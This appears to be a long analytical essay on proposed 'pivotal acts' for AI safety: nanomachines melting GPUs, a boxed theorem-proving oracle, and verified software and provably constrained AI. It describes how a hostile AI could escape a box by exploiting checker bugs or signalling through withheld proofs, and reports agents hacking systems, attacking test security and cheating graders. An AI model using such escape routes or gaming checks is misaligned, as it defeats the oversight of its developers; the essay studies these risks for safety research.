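Suppose that the world has *M* accelerators, meaning GPUs and other chips that can train AI, all equally fast, and that a dangerous training run needs *N* of them. If the machines destroy a fraction *f*, then (1 − *f*)*M* chips survive. To rule out the run even if one developer collects all the survivors, the machines have to leave fewer than *N*:

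(1 − *f*)*M* < *N*, and so *f* > 1 − *N*/*M*.

If *M* is 20 million and *N* is 100,000, which are illustrative round numbers, the machines must destroy more than 99.5% of the world's accelerators. If 100,000 chips could finish the run in three months, 25,000 could do roughly the same work in a year, so stopping a developer willing to wait that long would require destroying more than 99.875%. Better training methods would raise the required fraction further by reducing the number of chips a run needs.

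In practice a developer might fail to pool the surviving GPUs, because their owners won't sell them or because distant chips can't exchange data quickly enough. That lowers the fraction that must be destroyed, but probably not to a level ordinary sabotage could reach. An engineer who doubted such schemes cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke uranium centrifuges in Iran. The attackers designed it for one known target, probably with the resources of two governments, and by the engineer's account it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. The engineer also noted that companies keep spare computers in storage, where no software attack can reach them.

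New chips are a bigger problem than surviving ones. If factories can make 5 million accelerators a year, they can replace 100,000 in about a week. Machines that melted every chip on Earth but left the factories intact would therefore gain only the time needed to make and install enough new ones. This is why Yudkowsky's fuller versions have the machines stay in place and prevent new clusters.

People would then try to build computers that the nanomachines don't detect. CPUs can do much of the same work, though less efficiently. Chip designers could also study which features the nanomachines detect and make an accelerator without those features. When someone raised both points, the reply was that a team able to melt every GPU could take further steps to keep its advantage. That may be true, but each step would require the AI to design and release something else. The AI would no longer have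 a single task after which it could stop, and that limit was much of the reason for expecting a limited system to be safer.

If the nanomachines used a narrow definition of a GPU, people could work around it. With a broader one, they would destroy more computers and further disrupt the supply chains and other services that depend on them, which could seriously damage the economy.

### Governments and the team

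Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government or a coalition of governments to back the team. Dai thought that without such backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as the GPUs melted, confiscate its AI and use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things with little extra work, or at least credibly threaten to. But he admitted he didn't see how a team would realistically get into this position, even if it had solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of the large AI companies, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a decisive act. The closest scenario he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

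Dai doubted that Singapore would be enough. It would have just destroyed a great deal of other people's valuable property, so it would face severe legal and diplomatic pressure, and any major government would be tempted to take the AI and the team for itself. Someone suggested in reply that Singapore would be much less attractive to threaten if its ally could melt arbitrary objects. Dai also worried that nobody was working on the political side, in which case the plan would fail even if some miracle solved the technical problem.

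Yudkowsky's answer makes the act more likely to succeed but less safe. An AI that deters every army has far more power than one that disables chips, and the people who give it orders have that power too. One sceptic concluded that any truly decisive act would require the team to become a world government run with AI. The defender with the Moon base thought it plausible that an overwhelming display of force would make other countries give way for at least ten years, but preferred a plan that didn't depend on this.

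A government could carry out the act itself, which would remove the risk of arrest at home. Other governments would still have reasons to resist, particularly if they thought the first government intended to keep the only working AI.

### Whether such machines are possible

Most of the case that anyone could build these machines goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who set out the physics in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules mix and collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions and press them together so that only the intended reaction takes place, a process he called mechanosynthesis. With enough such steps, a desktop factory could build large products, including more factories, with every atom in its planned place.

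Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought this impossible. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of four letters between him and Drexler. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules that do much of the building in living cells, bring reactive molecules together without them.

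Smalley then pointed out that enzymes need water, and that nothing living makes a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes, because exact positioning would do what a solvent does in ordinary chemistry. Smalley accepted that a robot arm could force two molecules to react but thought the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

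Drexler seems to have been right that the fingers were not part of his proposal. But Smalley later asked how many reactions would really work, and neither of them could settle that by writing letters. The magazine The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. That is some evidence for the ideas, though surviving criticism is much easier than building a working device.

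Drexler's letter gives the GPU example limited support. His factories contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". They stand in one place, receive prepared materials on conveyors and run under computer control. A machine in the open air would have to find its own materials and energy. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a post about self-replicating machines of this sort, raises physical objections to several proposed designs. Large temperature differences don't last over very short distances, so a tiny machine can't melt and shape material as many 3D printers do. A machine made largely of something rare would also struggle to find enough of it to reproduce, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

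Some researchers tried to move from theory to experiment, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the computational physicist titotal, traces what happened to their efforts. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a collaboration that began in the early 2000s and chose diamond and related carbon structures for their strength. They expected to be assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030.

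One of their papers simulated what looks like the simplest possible job, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. Because a tool can't grip atoms at this scale, it has to bond with them and then break the bond, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing them to your hand. The atoms attached to the surface easily, but leaving them there took more energy than pulling them off again with the tool. A germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon-tipped one failed every time. This is a form of Smalley's stickiness problem that Drexler's reply about fingers doesn't answer. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, a result that titotal found surprising but couldn't properly assess.

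Only one experimental group joined the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether an atom had gone to the right place. The group switched to silicon and used mechanical force to operate a tiny switch. A reader noted that Drexler had picked diamond as a deliberately hard test case, so the failure is better evidence about his optimism than about nanofactories in general. Another reader had heard of at least two private companies still pursuing the idea.

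At the present rate of research, titotal expects Drexler-style nanofactories to take at least 60 years, if they ever work. Moriarty said that nobody had yet used microscope probes to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure atom by atom. Enthusiasts have been badly wrong about dates before. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

All this concerns human researchers, but the GPU example assumes a powerful AI. One commenter thought the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. The commenter put the chance that a general-purpose nanofactory of diamond-like material is possible in principle at about 80%, and at 95% if any material will do. Titotal answered that thinking isn't the only bottleneck. Good simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and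 find out why the last experiment failed. A highly automated laboratory could speed up much of this, but building one on the necessary scale might take more than a year. The commenter replied that research had become many times faster since 1600 and could speed up that much again.

DNA may offer an easier route. Researchers can already fold it into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Titotal considers this the most promising area of the field. But biological machinery generally works in water, and the inside of a running computer is dry and hot, so a DNA machine looks better suited to attacking living things than to melting GPUs.

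If titotal is right about the delays, the GPU task fails the sufficiency test, because rivals would have their own dangerous AI long before the machines were ready. The delays would also make nanotechnology a less likely way for a hostile AI to kill everyone soon, though it might use something else. Yudkowsky could drop the example without giving up his argument, since he has another task in mind. But he also uses it to estimate how much power any sufficient task needs, and calls it only a mild overestimate. If building and controlling the machines is much harder than he supposes, the overestimate may be large, which makes it more plausible that a weaker system could do a sufficient task.

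## An AI that only proves theorems

A developer who asks an AI to design nanomachines has to either trust the design or understand it. The developer doesn't have to do either with a mathematical proof, because a simple program can check it line by line, whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. An AI that only proves theorems therefore comes closer than any other candidate to passing the safety test.

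### How a small program checks a long proof

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Showing that 8,051 isn't prime may take many trial divisions before you find that it equals 83 × 97, but anyone given that answer can confirm it with one multiplication. A formal proof makes a whole theorem similarly easy to check. It breaks the argument into very small steps, each of which applies a fixed rule of logic to axioms or earlier lines. For example, if the earlier lines include "A" and "if A, then B", the next line may be "B". Checking the proof only requires confirming that each step follows the rules, not understanding why it was chosen.

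A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. AI companies have checked many of their recent results with Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2015. Lean has two main parts, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. A large part translates what a person or an AI has written into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks the translation step by step, so people don't have to trust the large part to get the logic right. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

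Machine checking can settle cases that human referees can't. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. AI has made this kind of work much faster. In 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with little supervision, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

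However, Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that somebody still has to confirm that this statement describes the real problem. If the statement leaves out a condition, Lean may accept a valid proof of something trivial.

### The boxed oracle

The proof oracle on Arbital comes from a dialogue in which Alice keeps proposing safer machines for answering questions and Bob finds ways for a hostile AI to escape from them. Bob worries that the AI could manipulate the person who reads its answers, so Alice limits the answers to a few bits. She would ask the AI which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger. Bob replies that a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer the future toward another hostile AI.

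In Alice's final design, people choose a statement in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. The AI has a fixed time to look for a proof. A checker outputs 1 if the AI's proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The operators then destroy the proof without reading it. About one bit of information leaves the box, at a set time so that the AI can't send a signal by answering early or late.

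This removes the main risks of the nanomachine plan. Nobody reads anything the AI wrote, so it can't persuade anyone or hide a trap in a design. If the checker works and the axioms are consistent, a 1 means the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the AI is hostile. A 0 is much less informative, because the statement may be false, the axioms may be unable to settle it, the proof may be too hard to find in the time allowed, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it.

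A hostile AI can gain some influence by withholding proofs. If it could prove all of *n* theorems, it could choose which proofs to return in 2ⁿ ways, so twenty theorems would give it about a million possible messages. The operators can limit this by asking few questions and never acting on a missing proof.

The checker is a more serious weakness, because it has to read a long file from an AI that may be hostile. The file might exploit a bug to get a false 1 or take control of the computer running the checker. Using several independently written kernels makes a false 1 less likely, and isolating the computer and destroying it afterwards limits what the AI could do if it took control. The AI might also find a physical way to send signals, and somebody might steal the AI or take it out of the box to make it more useful.

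Bob still concedes that the complete system might work. Its safety depends on how little the box as a whole can do, not on the AI inside being weak.

### Choosing a theorem

Bob's remaining objection is that the oracle is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Nobody has named a theorem whose truth would save the world. Bob adds that researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want, since most of their work is thinking up theorems. He estimates that if they had always had the oracle, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would be only a week or a month ahead.

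Alice then proposes letting the machine suggest theorems, perhaps with an outline of a safe AI design. But Bob thinks the machine could hide a fatal flaw in the outline. The change would make the oracle more useful by restoring the kind of influence the box was meant to remove. Arbital acknowledges that a reader might still think of a decisive use for the original oracle, and says MIRI would then make it a high research priority.

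Yudkowsky took the same position in his 2021 alignment debate with Ngo. He said that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He added that he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

Yudkowsky's example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns whole numbers *a* + *b* = *c* that have no common factor. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. In 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so *r* is 6, which is less than *c*. The conjecture is that for any ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have *c* > *r*^(1+ε). Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. The scenario assumes that the task is sufficient, so the only remaining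 question is whether anyone could build the prover safely.

Yudkowsky thought people could plausibly build an AI that only proves theorems by making what he called a shallow mind. It would learn an enormous number of simple proof patterns by practising against itself, and make up for its lack of understanding with a large memory and a very long search. Human mathematicians form deep abstractions, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI that did the same would be more likely to also learn to manipulate people.

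Even the shallow prover would need some way to choose what to try next. People prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, which is a way of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky suggested that an outer search program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, could make that choice. He thought such a program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

Ngo doubted that the prover had to be shallow. He imagined a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than any person but perhaps understood nothing else. He expected that an AI trained to prove theorems could far exceed human ability without having goals about the real world. He cited GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on memorised shallow patterns, so it didn't show what a deep reasoner would be like.

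They roughly agreed that the way to recognise a shallow system is to give it a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky noted a difficulty. He would have liked to say that a model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle with those sides, but Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that the two skills were more closely related than that example implied.

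### What AI has proved since 2021

DeepMind came fairly close to Yudkowsky's shallow prover in 2024. Its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry systems, which combined a language model with search, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary prose and without tools. Its developers described it as a general-purpose model with very little training specific to the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). They said the same reinforcement learning system had produced OpenAI's general agent, which carries out tasks on a computer.

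Progress on research mathematics was also fast. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thought AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof. In September the research organisation Epoch AI declared that Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, was saturated.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719. It also revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An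 AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The rest could still contain errors that only a specialist would find.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published no readable version because his attempts to get one from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was a one-line definition already in the library, which Alpöge hadn't written.

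This was much like using the proof oracle, because people had fixed the statement in advance and a machine checked a proof that nobody fully understood. But Alpöge had guided Claude through repeated attempts, and mathematicians can now study the proof for new ideas, neither of which a boxed oracle would allow.

The ABC conjecture still appears to lack a machine-checked proof. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012, and other mathematicians have disputed it ever since. A group that wants to check it in Lean was still suspending judgment in July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of the group's members couldn't see how one corollary followed from the theorem before it. Mochizuki's own progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), contained only skeletal code for that step.

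General models, not narrow provers, produced the strongest of these results. OpenAI's manuscripts came from one of its internal frontier models, and Alpöge used an unreleased version of the Claude chatbot, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast that developers would stumble on general systems before they learned to build equally able narrow ones. But companies had commercial reasons to build general models and could then use them for mathematics, so the results don't show that a narrow prover would fail. A company could put a general model in the box, but it would probably be better at attacking the checker than a narrow prover, and the company would go on using other copies outside.

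AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, and it hasn't taken over the world, which also supports Ngo. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. But these models also learned about many other subjects, so they don't test Ngo's idea of a mind that understands only mathematics.

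It is also unclear whether the models understand mathematics deeply. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never combined. A system with a very large memory but shallow understanding might produce such a proof. The proof of the full hypothesis looked quite different to him at first glance.

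### The strategic effect

Arbital had listed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis among the events that wouldn't be pivotal, and that judgment has held up so far. The proof gave no AI developer a reason to stop and no new way to make a powerful system safe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects mathematicians who come to understand the new ideas to find uses for them, some of them practical. To do so, they would need to read the proofs, which the operators of a boxed oracle would have destroyed.

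The oracle's single bit often adds little, because people already believe most famous conjectures. If they think a statement is 99% likely to be true, learning that it is true conveys −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits. In November a committee of physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof that the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the equations. A decisive theorem would have to be one that people doubted, and knowing it was true would have to change what they do.

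Finding such a theorem is the part of mathematics AI seemed worst at. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. His remark predates the Riemann proof, so it may be out of date.

Yudkowsky thought the Riemann proof was strategically important as a warning. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. On that view, the proof is evidence that dangerous systems are closer, which leaves less time to find a decisive task.

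Cryptography may be the first field in which these abilities affect security. In early December the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* listed reports that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It also listed a story, marked as a rumour, that the US National Security Agency had issued warnings about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. A boxed oracle could help by proving that a fast attack on some cipher exists, so that defenders would know to replace the cipher without attackers learning the method. But this wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

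A theorem about a particular program or machine might be more useful, for instance by showing that an AI system can't take certain actions. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring such proofs from AIs, because people can check them without trusting the AI that wrote them. Someone would first have to state exactly which actions the system must never take.

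## Verified software and provably constrained AI

Two proposals would use machine-checked proofs to make AI less dangerous. In the first, AI verifies or rewrites the world's critical software so that no hostile AI or person can break into it. In the second, developers run only AI systems with proven limits on what they can do to the world. Both need a specification, an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. Specifying an AI's effects on the world is much harder than specifying what a program computes, because it may require describing people, viruses and power stations.

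An AI that escaped its developers' control would need computers to run on, and it would probably get them by breaking into other people's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes AI agents that have already broken into computers without permission, compromising the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking skill. If important systems could resist such attacks, an escaped AI would have trouble gathering resources, and powerful models would be harder to steal. Verified software would also strengthen the containment of an AI that its developers don't trust.

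### The cost before AI

Formal verification shows that a program works on every input its specification allows, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. One problem in *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 small programs, is to write a function that reverses the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the result is too large for the computer's format. Each pass of the program's loop moves the last digit of the number to the end of the result.

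To prove that this works, somebody has to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that continuing from the current position will give the right answer. After one pass, the program has 12 left to reverse and a result of 3, which still leads to 321. When no digits are left, the result must be correct. This invariant is easy to find, but the invariants of a large system may involve thousands of parts that affect one another.

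The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A flaw in this core can expose everything else. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put the proof alone at about 20 person-years.

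If verifying 8,700 lines of code takes 25 person-years, verifying 10 million lines at the same rate would take almost 29,000 person-years. The actual figure may be higher, since proofs have tended to become disproportionately harder as systems grow.

Verified software has held up well under attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the seL4 kernel and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The seL4 project also points to a study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The researchers spent about six CPU-years trying to find cases where CompCert, a verified compiler, produced wrong code. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested for which they could find none. But a proof guarantees nothing about the code it leaves out, which for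 seL4 included the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel.

### What AI can verify now

In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked them to write both the program and the proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw error messages between attempts. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver does much of the proving. The best single-model scores were 30.9% in Verus, a similar tool for the programming language Rust, and 17.9% in Lean. If a task counts as solved when any of the nine models solved it, the figures are 82%, 44% and 27%.

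Proofs still looked like the main obstacle in May 2026. The strongest model in *VeriContest* wrote a correct program from an ordinary description 97.51% of the time, but produced an acceptable proof only 13.82% of the time when given the specification and the program.

By October, a company that makes verification tools had solved the proof task for the whole benchmark. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the programs and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The model proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792. It completed the digit-reversal proof, including the invariant, in about two minutes.

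The two results aren't directly comparable because the earlier models had one attempt, while Opus could submit up to 40 proofs for each theorem and read the errors after each one. The company therefore also ran Opus on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. This suggests that feedback matters a great deal, although Opus might have seen some of the published Verus proofs in training. It had no existing Lean proofs of these theorems to copy.

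Larger systems are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real software projects, with 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the missing code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Every agent failed to finish the same ten projects, even when given the code.

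The agents often failed because they hadn't found invariants that several parts of a project shared. The successful ones wrote libraries of intermediate results and used them in many proofs. Verifying an operating system is more like this work than like reversing digits. The agents had only 90 minutes, and their models were older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better.

Tests on seL4 itself also provide some evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on parts of the seL4 proofs, and it proved 51.67% of the 660 theorems they had held back. GPT-4 had earlier proved 27.06% of a different set of 340. Both tests gave the models definitions and earlier results that people had worked out, so they don't show that AI could have verified the kernel from the beginning.

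AI has made proofs about small programs easy to produce, and proofs about whole systems will probably become easy too. People will then have to spend more of their effort on specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written verified code, notes that most benchmarks in this field supply the specification and test only the later stages. When the strongest model in *VeriContest* had to write the specification itself, it succeeded 57.16% of the time.

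Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. In *Vero*, some agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. This met the specifications because they didn't require speed.

### Skill at finding flaws

A proof checker can't protect against a bad specification. A hostile AI could write a specification that permits a backdoor, then give a valid proof that the program meets it. Weak agents may cheat as well. In *Vero*, the grader rejected the best agent's work for attempted cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove. So people, or an AI they have better reason to trust, need to control the specification.

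Working on existing software carries another risk, because a failed proof may show exactly where a program goes wrong, which helps an attacker as much as the programmer fixing it. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that the benchmark's own code or specifications were faulty, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Attackers could exploit similar errors in a bank's software.

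OpenAI encountered this dual-use problem with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warned that improving models could strengthen defences but also enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only the goal.

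In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Defenders therefore have to wait for some of the help they need, while a rival developer may release a similar model with fewer restrictions.

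To keep Astra safe, OpenAI relies on training, monitoring and restricted access rather than on the model being too weak to do harm. Its tests give some reason for hope. OpenAI set up tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so when it has a real opportunity to attack.

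A weaker system might be enough for much of the work. Writing a new program from a specification takes less hacking skill than searching old code for flaws. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest Claude model that did well in their study, the ten theorems that had cost the most to prove in one of their runs. It proved all ten at its two highest effort settings. They didn't measure how well it could hack, and the programs were small, but the result suggests that useful verification doesn't always require the most powerful models.

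The transition would be dangerous because defenders must fix every important flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Fixes also take time to reach every computer. After the transition, the advantage should shift toward defenders, because skill at finding a certain kind of flaw is of little use against programs that don't have it.

### What secure software leaves open

Even if all the world's critical systems ran verified software, a hostile AI could still persuade an employee to give it a password, and the login program would meet its specification by letting the AI in. It could pay people to build things or work on a biological weapon. A developer could also run a dangerous AI on its own computers, with every permission the AI needed.

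Supporters reply that secure software, like Shah's other imperfect measures, would still make a takeover more difficult, because a hostile AI couldn't gather computers and money by hacking. Unlike a limit on the AI's output, secure software wouldn't make useful work much harder. Other developers would also want it, since it would protect them from thieves and from each other.

Software security alone probably doesn't meet Arbital's standard, because persuasion would remain a route to catastrophe even if software were secure. At best, better security might gain time for something better.

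### Proving what an AI will do to the world

The second proposal tries to close the other routes. *Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, would require proofs not only for AI but also for physical machines that it might control, such as drones and DNA synthesizers. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three parts:

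- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings behave and respond to it.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee has to be quantitative but needn't be absolute. For example, it might put the chance of a certain harm below one in a million. The world model can leave out details that don't affect the specification. Where its builders are unsure, it should allow for more possibilities than will probably occur, so that the guarantee is conservative.

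David Dalrymple had earlier proposed an "open agency architecture" along these lines. AI systems would help people build the world model, and people would agree on what they wanted. The AI systems would then look for a plan that provably met those wishes. If this worked, developers could use a powerful AI for a decisive task without trusting its aims.

### A drone that must not hit anyone

Suppose a delivery company wants a drone that never hits a person. The AI pilot that chooses the route is a large neural network, so the company can't prove much about it. The company therefore adds a simple monitor. Whenever a sensor detects a person within a set distance, the monitor overrides the pilot and brakes until the drone hovers. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the brakes, whatever the pilot does.

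The specification can't be that the drone never touches a person, because someone could run into it while it hovers. So the company chooses "The drone never touches a person while it is moving."

The world model assumes that the drone flies no faster than *v* = 10 metres per second and can slow down by *a* = 5 metres per second every second. It starts braking within *t* = 0.2 seconds. People move no faster than *u* = 3 metres per second, and the sensor's error is at most *e* = 0.5 metres. The drone needs *t* + *v*/*a* = 2.2 seconds to stop, during which it travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 12 metres. A person could come 6.6 metres closer in that time. The safe distance is therefore

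*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *e* = 12 + 6.6 + 0.5 = 19.1 metres.

The company sets the monitor to 20 metres. If the sensor detects everyone before they get that close, the company can prove that the drone will meet the specification on every route, however people move within the speed limit.

The proof covers nothing beyond this, so the rest has to be assumed. A cyclist riding toward the drone at 8 metres per second would raise the safe distance to 30.1 metres. Someone might step out from behind a van five metres away, the sensor might miss a child lying in long grass, or a rotor might fail and the drone might fall. The theorem would still be true in each case, but its model wouldn't match the drone's actual conditions.

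The company could assume that people move faster and treat every detected object as a person. This would make the guarantee apply more often but the drone less useful, since it would have to stop for lamp posts. The company could also estimate how often its assumptions fail. If *A* means that they all hold, then

P(hit) ≤ P(hit | *A*) + P(not *A*).

The proof makes the first term on the right zero. Only tests and experience can give the second term. If an assumption fails on one flight in a million and the company operates 10 million flights a year, the proof will not cover about ten of them.

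The specification also has no rule about parcels, so the drone could drop a five-kilogram box on someone's head without violating it. The company could add one, but only if somebody thought of the problem. A powerful AI searching for unusual plans would be much more likely than a drone to find harms that nobody had thought to exclude.

### People and biology

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such gaps make strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats unrealistic in the near term. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but they didn't prove that the lander would reach the surface safely. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars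 mission fails.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and the human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of this kind, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection and compares the requirements for such a model to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

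A commenter on Dickson's article replied that the real proposals are narrower. For example, a DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it can't make any of the pathogens on a list, and that proof wouldn't require a model of the body. The commenter's other examples included computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

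This is a good reply to the claim that nothing useful can be proved about physical machines. But a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones, which a powerful AI might be able to design. Narrowing the question makes the proof easier but leaves more ways for an AI to cause harm. Persuasion may be the hardest case, because nobody has an exact model of how a sentence will affect its readers or a precise definition of harmful influence.

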